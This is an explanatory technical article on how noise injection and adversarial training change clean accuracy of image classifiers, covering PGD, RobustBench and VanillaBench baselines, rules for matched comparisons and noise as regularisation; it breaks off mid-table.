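# How Noise Injection and Adversarial Training Affect Accuracy on Clean Data

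## The networks compared and the accuracy figures needed

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values and gives each class a score. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers each layer multiplies its inputs by, until the answers fit a set of labelled pictures. Developers then count the network's correct answers on test data, which are labelled pictures not used in training. Even if a network does very well on this test, someone who knows its weights can often find a change to a picture that is too slight for a person to notice but makes a correct answer wrong. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example.

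Noise injection and adversarial training both aim to make a network's classifications harder to disrupt. Noise injection adds random values to the images or to quantities inside the network. Adversarial training trains the network on adversarial examples, which are generated anew as the weights change. Both often lower clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports clean test accuracy of 95.2% for one network design after ordinary training and 87.3% for the same design after adversarial training. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) found that clean accuracy fell as they raised the noise inside a network step by step.

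A network trained with injected noise and one trained on adversarial examples may both score lower on clean test data than a standard network, which is trained with neither. Each may have fitted its training pictures less well than the standard network did, or fitted them equally well but generalized less well to new pictures. Clean test accuracy can be the same in both cases, so the comparison needs more figures than most people collect.

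Nearly all the evidence comes from image classification, and most of it from a few datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes.

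### Noise injection: where and when

Noise can enter a network at its input, at its activations (the values that pass from one layer to the next) or at its weights. Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, cover all of these with one formula:

ṽ = v + α · η, with η drawn from a normal distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Here v is a pixel value, an activation or a weight, and ṽ is the same quantity with noise. In most work the experimenter fixes the noise level by hand. Rakin and colleagues instead set σ to the spread of the values v and learn the multiplier α during training. A noise level reported in other papers means little unless the reader knows what the noise was added to. A standard deviation of 0.1 is small for pixels that run from 0 to 1, but large for a layer whose weights mostly lie within 0.05 of zero.

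In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) treat input noise as noise at layer 0 and study the effect of adding noise deeper in the network, usually at the second convolutional layer. They compared independent noise on every unit with noise whose correlations match those of the changes an attack causes in that layer. Both kinds had the same variance per unit, so neither was stronger. Increasing the noise lowered clean accuracy in their experiments too.

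The effect of activation noise depends on whether it is added before or after the activation function, which bends or cuts off the weighted sum of a unit's inputs. *Internal noise in deep neural networks* (2026) compares the two positions in trained networks with one hidden layer of 20 units. Accuracy held up much better when the noise was added before the function, because the function filtered part of it out. Two papers that report the same level of "activation noise" may therefore have tested rather different disturbances.

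Besides making networks more robust to attack, weight noise is used to prepare them for chips that compute with analog memory devices. These chips store each weight only approximately, and *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier work that injects simulated hardware noise during training to compensate. Weight noise is not always Gaussian. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025), each weight receives a random number drawn uniformly between −a and a. The standard deviation of that noise is a/√3, so a = 0.1 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.058, and comparing a directly with another paper's σ overstates the noise by about 70%.

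The other choice is when to apply the noise. Training-only noise is on while the weights are being trained and off when the network is in use. Inference noise stays on in use, which makes the network stochastic, so the same picture can get different scores on different passes. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) put a noise layer before every convolutional layer, keep the noise on in both training and use, and add up the class probabilities from several passes before picking a class. About ten passes were enough in their tests.

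Liu and colleagues also tried adding noise only at inference, in a network trained without it. On CIFAR-10, with a design that reaches 92% without noise, clean accuracy dropped to about 20%. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports a milder effect. Noise of σ = 0.01 hardly lowered clean accuracy but gave no robustness, and restoring clean accuracy at higher noise levels required training with noise. Any claim that noise lowers accuracy therefore needs to specify the noise settings for both training and inference.

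### Adversarial training

Noise training minimises the network's average loss over random disturbances, the loss being a number that grows as the scores get worse. Adversarial training goes after the worst disturbance within a limit. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the objective for a finite training set in this way:

min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ) )

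Here θ is the network's weights, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th picture and its label, f is the network's output, and ℓ is the loss. The inner part maximizes the loss over changes δ to the picture, where the size of δ is at most the perturbation budget ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that maximum loss. The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the size of δ.

The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and most code divides them by 255, so the common budget for CIFAR pictures is written as 8/255. Under this budget, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Each of the other 3,071 values in the picture can also rise or fall by up to 8, independently of the rest.

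The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attack change a single value by about 127 steps out of 255, or all 3,072 values equally by about 2.3 steps each. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compares 186 adversarially trained networks with standard ones. Bunzel considers this ℓ2 budget a weaker threat than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and finds the smallest average loss of clean accuracy at the ℓ2 budget. The ImageNet networks in that comparison have an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

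Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so people search for a good answer. The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random change inside the budget and works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It moves every value by a small step α in the harmful direction, cuts back whatever has gone over the budget, and repeats. In symbols, for the ℓ∞ norm:

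δ̃ = δₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x + δₜ; θ), y))

δₜ₊₁ = max(min(δ̃, ε), −ε)

Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel value is already 7 above its original and the next step adds 2, the difference becomes 9, and the second line reduces it to 8. One ordinary training step then updates the weights using the altered pictures, and the search begins again on the next batch.

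Because PGD is only a search, robust accuracy, the share of pictures still classified correctly under attack, depends on how thorough the search is. Mądry and colleagues attacked the same CIFAR-10 network with a single gradient step, 7 steps of PGD and 20 steps of PGD, and measured accuracies of 56.1%, 50.0% and 45.8%, respectively. A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, so a robust accuracy figure is nearly useless unless the attack and its budget are named.

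The budget also includes the unaltered picture (δ = 0), so the worst-case loss can never be lower than the clean loss. A network that classifies its training pictures correctly under every allowed change must also classify the unaltered ones correctly. Training to reduce the worst-case loss therefore takes clean training pictures into account, although a network whose worst-case loss stays high may do badly on both clean and altered pictures.

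Rakin and colleagues combine the two methods. They train noisy weights on an equal mix of clean and adversarial loss, and keep the noise on while PGD generates the attacks. Adversarial training gave a clean accuracy of 84.9% with noise during attack generation and 71.0% without it.

### Six figures for each network

A full account of one network includes six accuracy figures, one each for clean, noisy and attacked versions of the training data and of the test data. Noisy inputs have random noise added at a stated level, which is the same for every network in the comparison. For a network trained with noise on its activations or weights, a test closer to its training would leave the pictures unaltered and switch the internal noise on. A stochastic network always runs with internal noise, and because that noise is part of the network, its clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered pictures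 with the noise on.

The train-test gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. It is called the clean gap when measured on unaltered images and the robust gap when measured on attacked ones. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines the robust gap this way and ties it to a specific attack, by default ten-step PGD. Theoretical papers usually define the gap as test loss minus training loss, so a positive number still means worse results on new data.

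Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, report four of the six figures for a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same design, VGG-19, on CIFAR-10. They give error rates, which convert to these accuracies:

| Network and inputs | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 100 | 89.55 | 10.45 |
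| Standard, attacked | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, clean | 100 | 73.66 | 26.34 |
| Adversarially trained, attacked | 99.98 | 41.08 | 58.90 |

The standard network has a robust gap of zero, the best possible value, because the attack succeeds on every picture in both sets. Xiao and colleagues call this a degenerate case. Ranking networks by gap alone would put this undefended network first, so a gap should always be reported with the two accuracies used to calculate it.

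Clean training accuracy is the figure people most often get wrong, because the training log appears to report it. The log usually gives accuracy on the images as they were used in training. Mądry and colleagues, like most people who train on CIFAR-10, randomly cropped and mirrored those images. In a noisy network the log also measures accuracy under noise, and in adversarial training it may cover only attacked images. The weights also change during each pass through the data, so the logged figure is an average over many versions of the network. Measuring clean training accuracy requires freezing the weights and running the whole training set through the network again, with cropping, mirroring, attacks and training-only noise turned off. All six figures should come from the same frozen weights, because they change differently as training continues. In what Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting,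 for example, robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises.

Readers can also mistake one measure for another because of its name. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) rightly separates clean training error from robust training error, but its "error" is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the pictures. A correctly classified picture whose correct class gets a probability of 0.6 contributes 0.4 to this average before division by the number of pictures, but nothing to an ordinary error rate. A network with 100% clean training accuracy can therefore have a clean training error well above zero by this measure.

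### Splitting the cost in two

Define the clean-accuracy cost as the standard network's clean test accuracy minus that of the treated network, in percentage points, so that a positive cost is a loss. For any network, test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the gap. Put that in for both networks and rearrange:

cost = (standard training − standard gap) − (treated training − treated gap)

cost = (standard training − treated training) + (treated gap − standard gap)

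All four terms are measured on clean data, so the drop in clean test accuracy equals the drop in clean training accuracy plus the growth of the clean gap. The drop in training accuracy measures poorer fit, and the growth of the gap measures poorer generalisation. Either can be negative.

These numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic:

| Network (invented figures) | Clean training (%) | Clean test (%) | Clean gap | Cost | Fall in training accuracy | Growth of gap |
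|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100 | 95 | 5 | – | – | – |
| Noisy | 97 | 94.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 99 | 86 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 8 |

The noisy network's test accuracy is only 0.5 points below the baseline's. Its training accuracy is 3 points lower, but the gap between its training and test accuracy is 2.5 points smaller. The adversarially trained network fits nearly all of its training pictures, but its test accuracy is 9 points below the baseline's, almost entirely because its gap is larger.

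Equal drops in clean test accuracy can also have different causes. Take two more invented networks, both at 91% on clean test data against the standard network's 95%. The first has 92% on clean training data, 8 points below the standard network, but its gap between training and test accuracy is only 1 point, 4 points narrower than the standard network's. Together these produce its 4-point drop. The second has 100% on clean training data, the same as the standard network, so its 4-point drop comes entirely from its wider gap of 9 points. Weaker noise, a larger network or longer training might help the first network, which fits its training data poorly. None of these is an obvious remedy for the second, which already fits all its training data, and more training data would be more likely to help.

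Both patterns occur in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw fit collapse when they trained networks that were too small against PGD. Some of these networks gave the same class for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues report that a large network on CIFAR-10 reached 100% clean training accuracy with either kind of training, while its clean test accuracy was 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The whole drop of 7.9 points therefore comes from growth of the clean gap. The same is true of the VGG-19 networks of Xiao and colleagues, whose clean test accuracy fell by 15.89 points with no fall in clean training accuracy.

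The identity balances whatever training figure is entered, though, so checking the total cannot catch a wrong one. Suppose the log of the invented adversarially trained network shows 70%, measured on attacked pictures, and somebody enters that instead of 99%. The fall in training accuracy becomes 30 points and the growth of the gap becomes −21. The sum is still 9, but the conclusion changes from poor generalisation to poor fit.

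The identity also can't be used to check whether the standard network was a fair baseline. If that network had reached only 93% on clean test data, still with 100% on training data, the hypothetical noisy network would show a gain of 1.5 points instead of a loss of 0.5, even though the noisy network's answers would be the same.

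## Choosing the baseline from which a loss of clean accuracy is counted

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues keep *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of networks built to withstand adversarial examples. In May 2026 the top network on its main CIFAR-10 list had a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The loss of clean accuracy is 1.1 points when counted from the only standard network on that list (94.78%) and 5.8 points when counted from the best standard network that Bunzel found for CIFAR-10 (99.50%).

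Someone choosing a network to deploy could have used the best standard one, so they give up roughly 5.8 points by choosing the robust one. But measuring the effect of adversarial training requires a baseline that differs from the robust network in nothing else, and neither of the two baselines meets that requirement. The standard network on the leaderboard is a WideResNet-28-10, with 28 layers and ten times the basic width. The robust one is a WideResNet-94-16, which is far larger and was trained on far more images.

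### How RobustBench measures robustness

Keeping the loss of clean accuracy small is easy if the network need not be robust. In late 2020, an early edition of the RobustBench leaderboard (*A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*) included a defence with 93.79% clean accuracy, one point below the standard network, but only 0.26% robust accuracy. A loss of clean accuracy therefore means little unless robust accuracy is also reported, measured in the same way for every network.

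RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings for the user to adjust. Some of them use the network's gradients, as PGD does, and others use only its outputs. A picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and colleagues demonstrate two of the attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, 46 of which the network classifies correctly before any attack. The first attack causes errors on 19 of these, and the second on one of the remaining 27. That leaves 26 out of 50, a robust accuracy of 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack on the same pictures.

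Published robust accuracy figures often fall when AutoAttack replaces the attack used in the original paper. One network from Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.42%. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the leaderboard's standard tool. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence.

The leaderboard accepts only networks that have useful gradients, run no optimisation while classifying, and always give the same output for the same picture. The last condition rules out stochastic networks, so the leaderboard's averages can't show how much noise at inference reduces clean accuracy.

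### The references in VanillaBench

Bunzel compares each of the 186 adversarially trained networks in the leaderboard's four tracks with several standard references. Three come from the rankings on the website Papers with Code: the best accuracy on the dataset, the median, and the median of the ten highest. Bunzel calculated these once from all entries and once without entries flagged as using extra training data. Another reference is the best accuracy published up to the robust network's own year, and the last is the published accuracy of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture.

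Bunzel subtracts the standard accuracy from the robust network's accuracy, so a loss is negative. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, for example, the difference is −12.01 points. The table below reverses the signs, so a loss of clean accuracy is positive. The references include entries that used extra data.

| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Cost against best | Against top-10 median | Against median | Against best of the year | Against matched architecture |
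|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 11.79 | 11.41 | 11.92 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 7.50 | 7.11 | 7.70 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 27.19 | 24.34 | 29.40 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 16.73 | 9.48 | 17.76 | 8.52 |

Matching the architecture reduces the average loss of clean accuracy by more than four points on CIFAR-10 and twelve on CIFAR-100. Matching the year changes almost nothing, because the best standard networks appeared early (2019–2020 for CIFAR, 2022 for ImageNet) and no later entry in the rankings has beaten them. On ImageNet, using the median network as the baseline instead of the best nearly halves the loss. The ImageNet ranking runs from 38.1% to 91.0%, so its median partly reflects which weak entries people happened to submit.

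These averages include some old and weak defences. The ten most robust networks in each track do better, here against references without the extra-data flag:

| Track | Mean clean accuracy of the ten (%) | Cost against best | Cost against median |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 93.65 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 93.80 | 5.70 | 4.90 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 74.87 | 21.21 | 15.13 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 77.94 | 13.06 | 4.56 |

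### How far to trust the matched figures

The matched-architecture column comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but it is also the least reliable. For 94 of its 184 matches, Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one as a proxy. WideResNet-70-16, which is popular for robust networks, is assigned the 95.34% accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, although the much smaller WideResNet-28-10 reaches 96.0% in the same study. A standard WideResNet-70-16 would probably do at least as well as WideResNet-28-10, so the proxy understates the loss of clean accuracy.

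The proxies also explain most of the cases in which a robust network beats its baseline. Bunzel counts two such cases, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 budget and one by 0.39 points on ImageNet. This is probably an undercount, because Croce and colleagues list three WideResNet-70-16 networks on the ℓ2 track that beat the proxy's 95.34%, at 95.74%, 95.54% and 95.51%. The best of the three used extra data. No directly matched CIFAR-10 network beats its baseline.

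When only direct matches are compared, the average loss of clean accuracy is 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, 4.04 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2, 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. Only the CIFAR-100 average changes much, and the cause seems to be a mistaken baseline. Bunzel reports that a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the CIFAR-10 figure; on CIFAR-100, a standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75%. The largest loss in the CIFAR-100 track, 34.48 points, implies the same baseline, since the leaderboard lists a WideResNet-70-16 at 60.86%.

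Six networks in the CIFAR-100 track have this architecture. If Bunzel compared all six with 95.34%, replacing that baseline with 80.75% lowers the average loss from 17.47 to about 15.2 points. Three hybrids that contain a WideResNet-70-16 probably have the same wrong baseline, and correcting those too lowers the average to about 14.0, almost the same as for the direct matches. About 14 points is therefore a better estimate than 17.47, although the direct matches cover only ten networks.

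Even when a robust network and its baseline share an architecture, they may not have been trained equally well. Bunzel trained no standard networks and took the baselines from papers and public code collections. Two standard WideResNet-28-10 networks differ by 1.2 points in clean accuracy, with 96.0% in the paper that introduced the architecture and 94.78% on RobustBench. For ImageNet, Bunzel chose weights from the original training recipes over those from improved ones. Better-trained baselines would have made the loss of clean accuracy larger. Copying figures by hand can also introduce errors. An earlier, wrong baseline for ResNet-18 had put one robust network 21.08 points ahead of the standard one.

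Extra data complicates the comparison further. The leaderboard flags 26.5% of the robust networks in its CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ track and 23.7% of those for CIFAR-100 as using extra data, but this excludes generated images. In the copy of the leaderboard in Carlini's *Initial Query*, networks trained with 50 million synthetic images are marked as using no extra data. Standard networks that used extra data can also go unflagged. Bunzel gives the same best standard accuracy with and without flagged entries on all three datasets, and on ImageNet it belongs to CoCa, whose developers pretrained it on huge outside image collections.

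Several figure captions in the study contradict its tables. According to one caption, every robust CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 64% or less, but their mean in the tables is 87.49%. Another caption gives a clean accuracy range of 79–95% for CIFAR-100, but the mean in the tables is 66.61%. The tables match the leaderboard's clean accuracies wherever the two can be compared, so they are the better source for citing VanillaBench.

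### The current leaders, and what more data did for them

The table below shows the leaders on RobustBench in May 2026 and three results from outside the leaderboard. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and robust accuracy second. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained ViT-L/2, a large transformer that divides an image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels.

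| Track | RobustBench leader | Clean / robust (%) | ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 / 73.71 | 95.76 / 74.97 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54 / 84.97 | 97.00 / 86.06 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22 / 42.66 | 82.45 / 44.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L | 78.62 / 59.68 | – |

Bunzel names other networks as the most robust, all of which use a technique called MeanSparse. The rankings differ because of the attacks used to measure robust accuracy. The best MeanSparse network for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack alone, but Croce and colleagues rank networks by the best-known figure, which is 73.10% for this network. Its clean accuracy is 93.60% in both sources.

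Robust networks have become much more accurate on clean images, and a large part of the gain comes from training on images that other networks generated. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 84.33% for a WideResNet-28-10 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10's own images alone. Wu and colleagues list later results for the same architecture: 87.50% with 100 million generated images, and 92.44% with 20 million from a better generator. The quality of the images evidently mattered more than their number. The clean accuracy of WideResNet-70-16 rose similarly, from 85.29% without extra images to 88.74% and then 93.25%.

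Wu and colleagues also varied the share of generated images, using a smaller transformer, ViT-B/2. Its clean accuracy was 77.16% with only real images, 93.28% when half the images were generated, and 94.40% when 90% were. With only generated images, clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 94.41%, and robust accuracy fell slightly.

Larger models and longer training added less. ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% after 2,000 epochs and 94.92% after 6,000. ViT-L/2 reached 94.75% after 2,000 epochs and 95.76% after 10,000. The CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench came from the same approach. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) worked out how robustness depends on network size, dataset size and the quality of generated images. Bartoldson's team then trained for 10,000 epochs with 300 million generated images, according to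 Wu and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained ViT-L/2 is 1 point more accurate on clean images than the standard WideResNet-28-10 on RobustBench, and 2.2 points more accurate under the weaker ℓ2 budget. But the standard network was trained without generated images and has about an eighth of the parameters. The proper baseline is a standard ViT-L/2 trained on the same images for the same time. Wu and colleagues didn't train one, so we don't know how much clean accuracy their network lost to adversarial training. Their results do show that a network this robust can classify 95.76% of clean images correctly.

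### Rules for a matched baseline

In a matched comparison, the two networks differ only in the treatment. The simplest way to do this is to run the same code twice, once with the perturbation budget ε or noise level σ under study and once with it set to zero. Any other difference that favors the treated network makes the measured loss of clean accuracy too small, and one that favors the standard network makes it too large.

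The choice of architectures to compare can turn a loss of clean accuracy into a gain. On ImageNet, RobustBench lists a clean accuracy of 64.02% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 76.52% for a standard one, a loss of 12.5 points. An adversarially trained Swin-L, however, scores 2.1 points higher than the standard ResNet-50.

Smaller mismatches can do the same to noise studies, where the effects are often small. Croce and colleagues' list of networks tested on blurred, foggy or otherwise corrupted pictures includes a PreActResNet-18 called "Gauss50percent", named after the Gaussian noise on half its training images. Its clean accuracy is 93.24%, which is 1.5 points below the larger standard network on the list but 0.2 points above the 93.02% that Bunzel gives for a standard ResNet-18. Neither baseline is an exact match, so neither settles whether the noise helped. Some noise methods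 also change the architecture. VOneNet, for example, has a fixed front end modelled on the visual cortex. Its baseline needs the same front end with the noise turned off, or any accuracy lost because of the front end will be attributed to the noise.

The baseline and the treated network should also train on the same images, including any generated ones. The measured loss of clean accuracy will be too small if only the treated network gets the extra images, and too large if the baseline comes from a public ranking whose top entries were pretrained on outside data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet, Bhagwatkar and colleagues, 2025) studies adversarial training that starts from a pretrained network, which many people now prefer to starting from random weights. The baseline for such a network should start from the same pretrained weights and get the same further training on clean images,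 because a baseline trained from scratch would usually be less accurate, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

Augmentation means altering training pictures in ways that keep their labels valid, such as random cropping and mirroring. If it improves clean accuracy, using it only for the treated network makes the loss of accuracy look too small, and using it only for the baseline makes the loss look too large. NoisyMix combines augmentation and injected noise with a penalty on unstable outputs. On RobustBench, a ResNet-50 trained this way has 76.90% clean accuracy, slightly above the standard model's 76.72%. AugMix, an augmentation method, reaches 77.34% with the same architecture, so the small gain from NoisyMix is not evidence that noise helps. Input noise is also a kind of augmentation, so the baseline should omit the noise but keep the cropping and mirroring.

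Training length is hard to match fairly. Training only the treated network for extra epochs reduces the measured loss of clean accuracy. ViT-B/2, for example, gained 0.57 points of clean accuracy between 2,000 and 6,000 epochs. But a schedule just long enough for the standard network can stop a slower-learning treated network too early and exaggerate the loss. Giving both networks the same number of weight updates is a sensible default, provided both accuracies have levelled off by the end. Matching computing time instead would give the standard network about eleven times as many updates if the treated network trains against a ten-step attack, because each treated update then needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

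Tuning effort is probably the hardest mismatch for readers to check, since papers seldom report how many settings the researchers tried. Comparing a carefully tuned treated network with a standard network left at default settings makes the loss of clean accuracy look too small. The loss looks too large when the treated network uses settings chosen for a different network. The adversarially trained ViT-B/2 of Wu and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 75.06% with the optimiser usual for WideResNets and 94.35% with another optimiser. Each network should get the same number of tuning trials, judged on validation images outside the training and test sets.

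The metric used for tuning also matters. Wu and colleagues train with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a penalty, weighted by a factor β, to the clean loss for changes in the network's output under attack. They measured 95.21% clean and 71.22% robust accuracy at β = 2, and 94.35% and 71.31% at β = 3. Choosing by robust accuracy alone means taking β = 3, which gives up 0.86 points of clean accuracy for 0.09 points of robust accuracy. Researchers studying noise injection face the same choice when they set σ.

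The measured loss of clean accuracy can also depend on which checkpoint of each network is used. Wu and colleagues kept the last one. The WideResNet study whose set-up they followed held back 1,024 training images and kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on them. That checkpoint need not have the highest clean accuracy, so comparing it with a standard network picked at its best clean accuracy tends to overstate the loss. Picking only the treated network by clean accuracy understates it. It is fair to use the last checkpoint of both networks or to pick both by clean validation accuracy, though the second rule may leave the treated network less robust than it could be.

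Training a network several times from different random starts shows how much of a difference in accuracy could be due to chance. The clean accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10 in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* had a standard deviation of 0.18 points over three runs. If a standard network varies as much, the difference between a single run of each network has a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. The leads of 0.39 and 0.40 points in VanillaBench are about one and a half times that, and they are the largest among 184 comparisons.

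## Noise used only in training: when it raises and when it lowers clean accuracy

Chance differences between runs matter even more for training-only noise than for adversarial training, because the effects are smaller. In the studies below, the effect of tuned Gaussian noise on inputs, activations or weights ranged from a loss of 0.3 points of clean accuracy to a gain of 1.7. Badly chosen noise did far more harm, with one network losing over 17 points when noise was used in every epoch (one pass through the training data).

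Training with noise makes the fitted function less sensitive to small changes in its input, which explains much of both the gains and the losses in clean accuracy. Accuracy rises if the lost sensitivity was to chance patterns in the training set, and falls if it was to real differences between the classes.

### What the noise adds to the loss

Take a picture x and add noise δ, drawn independently for every pixel value with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For small noise, the loss on the noisy picture is approximately:

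ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Now average over many draws of the noise. The gradient term disappears because the noise averages zero. In the last term, the products of noise on two different pixels also average zero, while the square of the noise on any one pixel averages σ². Only the diagonal of H survives:

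E[ℓ(x + δ)] ≈ ℓ(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

Training with weak Gaussian noise is roughly the same as training on clean pictures with a penalty on the curvature of the loss. The curvature is measured by the trace tr(H), the sum of the diagonal entries of the loss's Hessian H. Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ quadruples the penalty.

For squared error it is easy to see what this penalty does. With a single input and a single output, ℓ = ½(f(x) − y)², and its second derivative is:

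f′(x)² + (f(x) − y) · f″(x)

The second part can be positive or negative, and it averages to zero if f(x) equals the average label at x. That leaves the squared slope, so the noise favours flatter functions. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) credit Bishop's 1995 paper with linking input noise to regularisation in least-squares problems. Bishop's version is Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the size of a function's derivatives. For a linear model this becomes ridge regression, which penalises the squared weights. In *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, Dhifallah and Lu (2021) derive a weighted ridge penalty for a random-feature model, which is a network with a fixed random first layer. The equivalence with this penalty holds as the number of noise draws goes to infinity, so it describes training with fresh noise in every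 epoch better than training on one fixed noisy copy of the data.

Noise on activations works in much the same way. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, show that for squared error each noisy layer k adds its own term, and the main part of the penalty is:

R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

Jₖ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the values at layer k, where layer 0 is the input, and ‖Jₖ‖² is the sum of their squares. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the penalty weights these derivatives according to the predicted probabilities. For two classes the weight is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class, so it is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The penalty therefore falls mostly on pictures the network is unsure about.

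Camuto's team compared R with the higher-order terms the formula leaves out. In six-layer networks with 256 units per layer, R was larger than those terms at initialisation for noise variances from 0.1 to 4, and stayed larger over the first 100 training steps. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, networks trained with R in place of the noise had a similar test loss to networks trained with the noise throughout training.

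The penalty is an average over the noise, but each training step uses only one draw, which leaves randomness in the weight updates. *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2021) finds that this randomness has heavy, lopsided tails and makes the trained network worse. This suggests that networks trained with real noise will do less well than networks trained with the average penalty alone. The randomness may therefore cause some of the loss in clean accuracy, even where the penalty itself is useful.

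### When a smaller slope is better

Suppose y = βx exactly, where x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is a line through the origin with slope w. Training adds noise with σ = 0.5 to x. The average squared error in training is:

E[(βx − w(x + δ))²] = (β − w)² + σ²w²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = β/(1 + σ²) = β/1.25 = 0.8β. On noisy inputs, this slope has an error of 0.20β², lower than the true slope's 0.25β². On clean inputs, it has an error of (0.2β)² = 0.04β², while the true slope has none. Because the training data here are unlimited, there is no train-test gap to narrow, and the clean error comes entirely from the poorer fit.

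With few examples and unreliable labels, the same shrinkage can pay off. Let the labels be y = βx + e, where e is random with variance s², and let there be n examples whose x values have a mean square of 1. Ordinary least squares then gives β plus a chance error with variance s²/n. Fresh input noise with σ = 0.5 multiplies this slope by 0.8, which shrinks the chance error along with the true slope. The expected squared error on new clean inputs, measured against βx, is s²/n without the noise and 0.04β² + 0.64s²/n with it. For β = 1 and s = 2:

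| Examples (n) | Error without noise | Error with σ = 0.5 | Best σ | Error at best σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.296 | 0.63 | 0.286 |
| 36 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.33 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.20 | 0.038 |

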